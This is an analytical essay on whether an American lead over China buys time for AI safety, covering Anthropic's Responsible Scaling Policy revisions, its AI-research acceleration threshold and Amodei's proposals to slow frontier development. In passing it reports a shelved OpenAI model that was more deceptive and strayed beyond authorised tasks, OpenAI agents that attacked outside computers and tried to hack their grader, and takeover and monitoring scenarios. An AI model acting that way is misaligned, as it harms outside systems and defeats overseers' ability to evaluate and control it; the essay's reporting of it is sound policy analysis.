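Months can also be a misleading unit when progress speeds up. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight index points, or four months. At the older rate of 14 points a year, that gap would have been about seven months. If progress is faster now, the same difference in ability gives less time for safety work, although AI may help researchers do that work faster.

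How much time they would need is even less certain. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies by the political will behind them. With strong international cooperation, there might be ten years for safety work. The US government alone might secure one to three years, and a leading company acting by itself would have two to nine months. Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months falls in the range Greenblatt thinks a determined government could secure, while today's lead over China is closer to what he estimates for a company acting alone.

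*Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan for a responsible company that is one to 12 months ahead of its nearest rival, American or foreign. The company keeps improving its models until they could take over most AI research, including safety research. It then pauses and uses most of its lead to make those models trustworthy and good at safety work. Pausing that late lets the models speed up this work. Finally, the company hands them the job of managing further progress, with some lead left so that they can proceed carefully.

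According to the roadmap, even if the company follows this plan, the most likely result is arguably that AI systems with goals their developers did not intend take control. In *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, a forum discussion, Greenblatt thinks that spending 5% more on safety than a company's short-term commercial interest requires would give a reasonable chance of avoiding such a takeover, but he still puts the risk at perhaps 50%. Amodei thinks disaster is less likely than that, so he can expect more from six months of safety work. But if Greenblatt is right, six months at the end of a fast race would leave even a careful leader with a serious risk of takeover.

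### Whether companies use the time

Some safety measures hardly reduce a lead. Scott Alexander argues this in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an Astral Codex Ten essay that defends both chip controls and safety rules. He estimates that repeating the tests that two independent evaluators now run would cost a large company about $25 million, around a thousandth of the cost of training a next-generation model. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time and delays would bring the total closer to 1% of the training cost. Stricter rules, such as outside audits, might add another 1%.

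Alexander thinks the United States has ten times as much compute as China, giving it a lead of one to two years. A 2% cost would reduce the advantage from 10 to about 9.8 times, which on a logarithmic scale is a loss of three to six days. By contrast, he cites projections that large-scale chip sales to China could cut the advantage to about two times. If he is right, Amodei conceded too much when he accepted that safety legislation would let China jump ahead.

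This is a strong defence of testing and disclosure rules, but it does not cover the case in which a test finds something alarming. If developers then have to stop for six months, the pause sets them back six months. The argument that a national lead gives time for safety work matters most in that case.

There is some evidence that companies will wait. In April 2026, under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first access to those capabilities. The Chinese model Kimi K3, released three months later, was still much weaker at hacking, so defenders did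 have a head start.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test of whether a company will hold back a model because of its behaviour. OpenAI shelved the model's planned October release after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took the top score on Epoch's index before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the decision may have set OpenAI back. The attack by OpenAI's own agents that summer had probably also made another failure look more damaging.

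Neither company is known to have stopped developing more capable models during these delays. Limiting a release costs revenue, gives defenders time, and keeps the model's answers away from companies that would copy them. It uses up little of the lead in capability, because researchers can keep building the next model. Anthropic's November pause, as announced, also concerned general release. The six months in Amodei's example, by contrast, might involve halting development, which is harder for a company to accept.

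These cases are encouraging, but they weaken the claim that caution requires a long lead. OpenAI held a model back while Anthropic was close behind and China was only months behind. Anthropic could reply that a close race allows only short delays. That is plausible, though nobody has yet seen what an American company would do with a two-year lead.

Some people doubt that the United States would use such a lead well. The person who started the forum discussion about China expected that a government would eventually have to shut down or take over profitable AI projects, and was not confident that the US government would do it. One commenter replied that American companies would be more willing to stop if China were far behind, because the extra time would make their safety work more likely to succeed. Another supported a larger American lead mostly because the United States could then use more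 of it for safety work without needing China's cooperation.

All this still requires American companies to stop together. Amodei told Schneider that they can, because one law can bind them all. He said the threat of legislation also helps, since a responsible company makes its careless rivals look like good targets for regulators. He saw no authority that could bind both the United States and China. This is a good reason to expect coordination to be easier among American companies, but Congress has not yet passed a law that would make them all stop. Until it does, the third row of the slack table describes Anthropic's position better than the first.

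### Whether China would accept being behind

The argument also assumes that a follower will not respond to a large American lead by taking bigger risks. In the Armstrong model, a team that is far behind has no reason to cut back on safety, because it cannot win anyway. Alexander thinks this is roughly how China behaves now. He describes a "fast follow" strategy in which Chinese companies accept models one to two years behind America's while they build up chip production, and try to win by using AI more widely in factories, robots and weapons. He thinks most Chinese leaders do not believe in superintelligence, or they would be far more alarmed by such a gap.

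That could change if they came to believe that second place was intolerable. In an essay for Lawfare, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib warn that a country that came second could be annihilated in a war with an opponent whose AI had given it unassailable military dominance. A government that believed this might accept a high risk of losing control of its own AI to catch up.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) objects to the whole idea of a safety buffer. It starts from what supporters of a race to superintelligence already assume, citing Amodei's entente essay among others. They assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. On those assumptions, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to strike first, perhaps with a cyberattack or conventional missiles aimed at data centres, in the hope that the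 war would stay limited.

They consider three ways the United States might avoid this danger, and see a problem with each. China might not realise what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. American developers might hide their progress, but their data centres are so large that this would be very hard. Chinese leaders might think their chance of winning was good enough that they did not need to attack, but they would believe that only if the race were close, and then the safety buffer would be "completely absent". A lead that gave the United States enough time for safety work could therefore provoke China to attack.

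Spying makes the problem worse because China could erase the lead by stealing American models, and would have more reason to use force if it couldn't steal them. Amodei accepts that theft would erase the lead. He told Schneider that keeping the best models from government spies for two years would be "quite challenging", but thought it possible with help from American counterintelligence and from AI models that are good at cybersecurity. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

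Katzke and Futerman think both countries would do better to hold back. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. They call this a trust dilemma, and argue that inspections could solve it by giving each country moderate confidence that the other is holding back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a formal model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

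The result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 12 instead of 2, each country would do better to race whatever the other did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman set it low because the winner might lose control of its AI, start a war or see a few people seize power at home. In 2025, Amodei thought the evidence of such dangers was too weak to stop two superpowers from racing. He told Schneider that they would race by default, but that treaties were worth pursuing because they might make things 10% safer.

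Defenders of a lead can also reply that staying ahead in technology is different from racing to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman make this distinction too, and chip controls could serve even a country that had agreed not to build superintelligence. They also concede that if AI improves military power gradually, other states can probably keep up and nobody gains a decisive advantage. A lead would then be less provocative, but it would also provide less of the protection Anthropic wants. Anthropic cannot easily rely on this reply, because it expects a "country of geniuses" by 2028 and says that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression. Such an advantage may deter aggression once it exists, but Katzke and Futerman fear an attack before then.

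Even a peaceful follower eventually catches up. A commenter in the forum discussion observed that the realistic choice is usually between China getting the same abilities 3 to 6 months after the United States and 6 to 12 months after, and rarely between American and Chinese AI. In the Armstrong model the race ends with the first AI, but in reality a second and possibly unsafe one would follow. Six months of American safety work would make only the American system safer unless Chinese developers also used the results.

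Amodei told Schneider that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. That would work best if the methods took few resources. The ai2040 roadmap warns that competitors in a hurry will refuse a solution that takes too many, which would leave the leader to either stay ahead of them permanently, get governments to restrain them, or sabotage their projects.

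## How the Responsible Scaling Policy treats less careful rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has always included a rule about reckless competitors, which Anthropic has rewritten twice. The rule largely determines whether Anthropic would keep its promise of caution in the kind of close race it warns about.

### From emergency exception to general rule

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause had one exception, which a merely careless rival would not have triggered. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help to stop it. Anthropic would do so only in consultation with government authorities, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

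The October 2024 revision replaced the exception with a much broader footnote, which stayed in place through 2025. In the main text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. But under the footnote, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic's own model would then add little to the danger. If it did so, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall level of risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

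In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) made competitors' conduct part of the general rule. An appendix requires Anthropic to delay in only two situations. If Anthropic is clearly in the lead, it must delay only until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If all its close competitors are demonstrably careful, it must at least match their precautions. If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to catch up but not necessarily a delay.

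Every version has therefore had a clause about rivals, and the main change is in what Anthropic must do when it cannot tell what they are doing. The older rules required it to hold a model back unless it concluded that a rival was dangerous. The current policy requires a delay only if Anthropic has good evidence that its rivals are far behind or careful, so uncertainty no longer requires a pause. Anthropic warns in the appendix that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

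The duties to delay also cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating or dramatically speeding up AI research. A model that could help someone develop a new biological weapon but fell below that threshold would not trigger them. For such a model, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever its competitors do.

Version 3.4 is now in force. The four revisions since February did not change the three situations, but in April Anthropic added that it would also consider pausing in other cases. The addition answered readers who had wondered whether the new text ruled out a voluntary pause.

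### A rival three months away

Suppose a Chinese lab with weak safeguards is three months from building a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic is about to have such a model too, but its own safeguards are not ready.

| Policy in force | What Anthropic must do | What it may do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to October 2024 | Pause until its safeguards are ready | Loosen its rules only if the rival threatens an imminent global catastrophe | Anthropic, in consultation with government authorities |
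| October 2024 to February 2026 | Hold the model back unless it invokes the footnote | Lower its safeguards, if it acknowledges the overall risk and presses Washington to regulate | Anthropic; the footnote names no one in particular |
| Since February 2026 | Assess the risk and publish its reasoning | Go ahead or pause | The chief executive and one officer, sometimes with the board and an oversight trust |

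The 2023 policy would almost certainly have required Anthropic to stop, because a rival three months from a dangerous capability is not yet causing a catastrophe. The 2024 footnote would probably have let Anthropic continue, since a rival that close is arguably about to cross the threshold.

Under the current policy, neither duty to delay applies. Anthropic is not clearly in the lead if a competitor will soon have a similar model, and it cannot have strong evidence that all its competitors are careful when one of them is not. The policy does not define "soon", but it would be odd not to count three months as soon.

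Anthropic would still have to explain in a published risk report why the benefits of its model justified the dangers. If it argued that other companies' models would be dangerous anyway, it would also have to compare its precautions with theirs and describe what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the trust might then have to approve the report. These are useful checks on a bad decision, but none requires a delay.

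The result would be almost the same if the rival were OpenAI instead. The 2023 exception gave a rogue state as an example, and an American company would be harder to describe as a clearly bad actor, but the later versions refer to other developers or competitors without distinguishing between countries. The RSP's treatment of a rival depends on how careful the rival is, whereas Anthropic's papers on China give the most weight to which government it answers to.

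A careless American rival would excuse Anthropic from its own policy just as well as a Chinese one would, and there is usually an American one closer behind. This counts against the suspicion that Anthropic talks about China to excuse itself. But the policy does not account for a difference that Anthropic stresses elsewhere, which is that Congress could force OpenAI to be careful but not DeepSeek. Lobbying the US government, as the 2024 footnote required, is a sensible response to a reckless American company. It would help against a Chinese one only if the government could slow that company down or reach an agreement with Beijing.

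Chip controls could make the RSP stricter in practice. At present, Chinese laboratories are close enough that their weak safeguards could release Anthropic from its duty to match careful competitors. If chip controls kept all of them two years behind, the duty would depend only on strong evidence about the safeguards of companies such as OpenAI and Google, which disclose more. This is perhaps the most direct link between Anthropic's two positions, though Anthropic does not make this argument in the policy.

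Even a very long lead over China would not trigger the duty that applies when Anthropic is clearly ahead, because the policy also counts American competitors.

### Why Anthropic gave up the unilateral promise

Anthropic presents the February change as a response to a collective action problem. The overall danger depends on what every developer does, so a company that stops alone may achieve little. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough that it wanted to prepare. It had also found fixed lists of future safeguards too rigid, because nobody could specify in advance which tests and protections would be needed.

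Changing the rule early has some merit, because a company that expects to break a promise under pressure should say so beforehand. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, so the old promise was never as binding as many people thought. Anthropic also now promises to acknowledge when one of its models poses a significant danger in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the danger from other developers' models. It probably would not have volunteered this if it wanted to use its competitors as an excuse.

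The change still weakens Anthropic's commitment when people would most want it to hold. The duty to delay disappears when several developers are careless, which is a more dangerous situation than one where all are careful. Anthropic replies that its own pause would then do little good. That argument is weaker the more Anthropic's model differs from those already available. The company often has one of the best models, and a better model can do harm that existing ones cannot, and rivals can copy it.

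The argument also becomes dangerous if everyone uses it. Suppose four companies each have a risky model almost ready. Each could reason that the other three will release theirs anyway, so its own adds only a little risk. All four then release, even though they might all have preferred to wait. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is meant to prevent this, because companies that can show one another they are being careful can all commit to waiting. This works only if they publish enough for the others to check, and a single secretive company near the frontier is enough to release Anthropic from its promise.

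A softer policy may also have effects outside Anthropic. GovAI notes that such company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic hopes other companies will copy its good practices, but they could also copy its clauses about rivals.

### Protecting the models from spies

A company that fears Chinese AI should be especially keen to stop the Chinese government from stealing its models' weights (their trained parameters), because whoever steals them gets the finished model without paying to develop it.

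The ASL-3 security standard, as Anthropic defined it in 2024 and 2025, was meant to stop criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies and untargeted state campaigns against many organisations, but not a state programme that specifically targeted Anthropic. Anthropic's October 2024 security plans included requiring several people to authorise temporary access to the model weights, planting fake weights to catch intruders and sweeping offices for listening devices. These measures would make a state's work harder, but Anthropic did not claim that they would stop a determined state.

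In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the standard further with version 2.2. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Eight days later, Anthropic had to meet the loosened standard when it activated ASL-3 for the first time, for Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic's reason was that the would-be weapon makers whom ASL-3 was mainly meant to stop were much more likely to get past the safeguards with a jailbreak than to obtain stolen weights, and few employees were capable of stealing them. For AI that automates research, Anthropic's concern was sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't require theft.

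That makes sense as a way of preventing those particular harms, but it is much less convincing for a company that also argues that the Chinese government must not have the best AI. An insider recruited by Beijing could hand over a leading US model, despite the years Washington had spent protecting that lead with export controls. Even without enough chips to run the stolen model widely, China could study it and train its own models on the results.

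Since February 2026, Anthropic has taken theft by states more seriously in the RSP, mostly in its recommendations for the whole industry. It thinks developers of AI that dramatically accelerates research should be able to show that possible theft, even by top-tier states, does not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe. This would probably require level four security on a five-level scale from RAND, a research organisation. Level four is meant to withstand most routine operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic thinks developers should also guard against malicious insiders, including their own chief executive.

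Anthropic does not promise to reach that level by itself. It plans ambitious security research and an "eyes on everything" system that would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It reported in April that it had launched the research projects. In July, according to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it stopped guaranteeing all regular-clearance staff access to unredacted risk reports, partly because some of the information was too sensitive. At least 200 employees must still see them.

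The industry recommendation comes closest to distinguishing between rivals by whom they answer to. Under it, developers need not treat one another as potential thieves if they are all subject to a credible safety regime, but those outside the regime remain a threat. A Chinese laboratory that joined would apparently no longer count as a potential thief, even though the Chinese government might still want the weights for military use.

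In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei names well-resourced states among the likely attackers and proposes that developers protect themselves from threats inside and outside the company. That is closer to what his argument about China requires. Anthropic asks Nvidia to give up billions of dollars in sales to China, so it should be willing to accept strict controls that slow its own researchers considerably to protect its models, even though perfect protection may be impossible.

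### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

The duties to delay depend on when Anthropic thinks it has reached its threshold for AI research. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is automating the research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

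In the policy's example of "twice the normal rate", more computing and better methods each normally bring a threefold gain a year, or ninefold combined. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because twice as much research does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

Anthropic has had trouble defining this threshold. In July 2026 it specified that the threshold would not be met if AI only made up for a slowdown in other sources of progress, even if progress without AI would have been half as fast. The company reasoned that such a trend might continue at a steady pace, whereas the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the threshold harder to reach.

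METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic later said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

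METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean a 76-fold gain in a year instead of 81-fold. "Less than two" was accurate, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

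METR also spent 11 weeks studying the acceleration itself, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

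Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. This is a fair reason to withhold research secrets, but companies that keep such evidence from one another will struggle to prove how careful they are, so the promise to match careful competitors may rarely apply.

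Within days of METR's reports, Anthropic decided it had met the threshold. On 2 November it told prospective investors that it might do so imminently, and admitted that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the whole company. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public seems to have learned of a major safety decision from a share prospectus.

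Acting on a forecast is more cautious than waiting for proof, since test results reflect research that has already happened. But Anthropic does not specify in the filing which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, so outsiders cannot check the forecast.

Reaching the threshold called for the company's planned measures but did not automatically stop anything. Those measures included the logging system, systematic tests of whether its models have dangerous goals, and stronger internal attempts to break its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed a version of the last measure in October, nearly three months early. Its automated system for finding jailbreaks focuses on chemical and biological weapons. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

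The threshold should also make outside review harder to avoid. Anthropic must get a full external review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a highly capable model. Before that point, review was largely at its discretion, although the trust could demand one. The trust had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, write that when METR reviewed that report's section on misaligned models, Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing. In a full review, reviewers would have to keep confidential information secret but could otherwise publish any criticism. It is unclear whether the next report, due by February 2027, will count as covering a highly capable model if Anthropic has met the threshold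 only by forecast.

The rival clauses now matter in practice, because Anthropic expects such models soon and has to ask whether it must delay them. Based on the public evidence, it probably does not have to, even without considering Chinese laboratories. OpenAI is so close that Anthropic lacks clear evidence that it is alone in the lead. It would also be hard for Anthropic to claim strong evidence that every close competitor has the danger under control, since OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers that summer.

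Anthropic still paused general releases and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). It also said it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving future ones. Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), calls the waiting period hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that extremely dangerous AI is only six generations of Claude away once self-improvement starts, in which case the waits would total just 12 weeks.

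The six-week delay is better evidence of caution than the two-week wait, because it holds up development while competitors are close behind. The RSP probably did not require either, so Anthropic was more careful in November than it had to be and could end both delays without breaking the policy. Whether they continue depends on the judgement of the people in charge and on pressure from competitors, investors and governments.

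## Slowing down while keeping export controls

According to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA* (Puel, 2026), Amodei thought in January 2026 that it was impossible to slow AI down, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. By September he had written an essay calling for a slowdown, in which he also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

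### Why Amodei changed his mind

The US government still held the January view when Amodei dropped it. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "because the Chinese won't pause", in remarks quoted by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Opinion inside the companies was shifting toward a slowdown. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, another think tank. On the day Bessent spoke, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives (Mok 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

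Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days later and gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack by OpenAI's agents, which had sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He said similar but milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, and that every frontier developer should act as if OpenAI's incident had happened to it.

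He also said he had seen little sense in earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment, he argued, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, which makes extra time more valuable.

These points concern the dangers of AI and what researchers could do with more time, but not China, so Amodei still had to answer his own January argument. He answered that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Bauschard quotes the passage, in which Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". Amodei expects Chinese projects to run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if they escaped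 those risks, he thinks China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control but assuming, when he discusses China, that AI will obey the Chinese state. The two fears are compatible, since Amodei treats loss of control and Chinese domination as separate possible outcomes. But they call for different policies, and the more likely loss of control is, the less an American lead is worth protecting.

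The US lead over China is probably between four and nine months, which is shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hopes to gain by slowing down. By his own rule, American companies cannot take that much time unless the lead grows or China slows down too. He is therefore consistent in asking for both tighter chip controls and a slowdown, but he needs either the controls or the talks with Beijing to work.

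### The three steps

Amodei's plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order. Anthropic committed to only the first by itself.

That step is to give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing, employee-like access to a company. The evaluators check whether the company follows its safety practices and keeps its promises, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's concession that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

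Amodei compares these embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. He is right that METR cannot stop a training run, but evaluators could still help competitors trust one another. Anthropic's duty to match careful rivals depends on strong evidence that they are being careful, and an evaluator inside each company could provide that evidence without the power to punish.

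By late November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House had issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which in Amodei's words "advocated similar steps across the industry". Companies can still refuse to take steps that are only advocated, which is presumably why he still wants a law.

The second step is for frontier companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Leaders of other companies reacted warmly. According to Mok, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct that evening.

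In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Leicht and Singer (2026) point out that the industry has no standard for "paced" development. A standard might limit what models can do, how much computing power goes into research, or how companies divide their resources between running current models and building new ones. Leicht adds that if one major developer refuses to take part, the risk barely falls.

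The third step is for the United States and other democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. When Amodei restated the plan in November, he named China and added that the United States should coordinate while "holding the line on export controls".

### A law to set the pace

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlines a law with five parts:

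- Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test and audit frontier models.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would stop companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models for its first 60 to 90 days. An agency could lengthen this waiting period substantially.
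- To pace the frontier more generally, Amodei favours blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The speed limit is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without people intervening or understanding what it does. He notes that companies have used AI for years for routine work such as filtering data, so banning all AI help with AI research would make little sense. A waiting period gives people time to study a model before they use it to help develop the next one.

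Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with the federal rules. His plan also lets a government agency decide how long the wait lasts. That partly answers Karpf, who asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself.

Anthropic has voluntarily started some of this, with its 14-day waiting period, its six-week delay to pretraining and its pause in general releases. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) used a forecasting model built by Lifland’s organisation, the AI Futures Project, to estimate how much time such measures would gain.

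| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week delay to pretraining does much less. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so the later training run can use better methods.

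These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait would apply to every small improvement. They still help test whether Amodei's two requests are compatible. A two-month delay would use up half of a four-month lead, and a five-month delay would exceed that lead by a month. If the lead is closer to nine months, Congress could pass the speed limit without any promise from Beijing and the United States would stay ahead.

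Lifland's main objection is that a slowdown limited by the US lead over China is nowhere near enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any plausible lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show Beijing that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing, and the US would look for ways to slow China down. That fallback is quite close to Amodei's main plan.

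In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". An agreement with China would remove only the objection that it is infeasible. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* reports that in December he said a temporary halt might be worth considering if other major countries joined. He doubted that such an agreement would last and preferred a mixture of national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation. His openness to a coordinated halt suggests that his objection to a pause depends more on feasibility than his November wording implies.

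Part 2 discusses China briefly. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei as arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China, including the three export bills that Anthropic backs, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. That is a good answer for a delay of two months, but for the year or two that Amodei mentioned in September, it works only if the bills lengthen the lead considerably.

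### Whether Anthropic has to wait for anyone

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, responded to the September essay by asking why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). No American law stops Anthropic from delaying the training of its next model.

Amodei argues that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If Anthropic stopped alone, it would lose its commercial advantage almost at once because OpenAI is so close behind.

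This is Bessent's argument about China applied to companies. Bessent says America cannot pause because China won't, and Anthropic could say it cannot pause because OpenAI won't. In both cases the argument rules out a long halt by one side but gives little reason to reject short delays or precautions that take little time or money. Anthropic announced its waiting period and its delay to pretraining more than two months after Amodei called for slower progress. Sacks's challenge was therefore fair in September, and Anthropic has since met part of it.

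Companies may need some form of government permission to slow down together, because competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, and Leicht notes that some people think the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating. If Sacks wants the companies to go ahead, the administration could help by promising not to prosecute a narrow agreement on safety.

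### How chip controls could pay for a slowdown

This section has so far measured the American advantage in months, which Parrack (2026) considers the wrong measure. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, he argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, which it would keep during a slowdown. The US could use those chips to run more AI researchers and more experiments, or to deploy more AI in the economy and the armed forces.

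Greenblatt's formula for software progress suggests that American laboratories with as many researchers as Chinese ones and nine times the compute would progress about 2.7 times as fast. If they slowed down until they were three months behind and then returned to full speed, they would catch up in a little under two months. If AI did all the research, so that the research workforce grew with the number of chips, catching up would take less than two weeks.

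Recent history suggests this is too optimistic. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average since 2023. If American laboratories had been moving 2.7 times as fast, the gap would have grown to years. Chinese companies have presumably kept up by learning from American methods and outputs. Several American companies also split the country's chips among them. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute when the United States cannot. An American company that fell behind could also learn from published Chinese models, but it would be rash to count on catching up in weeks.

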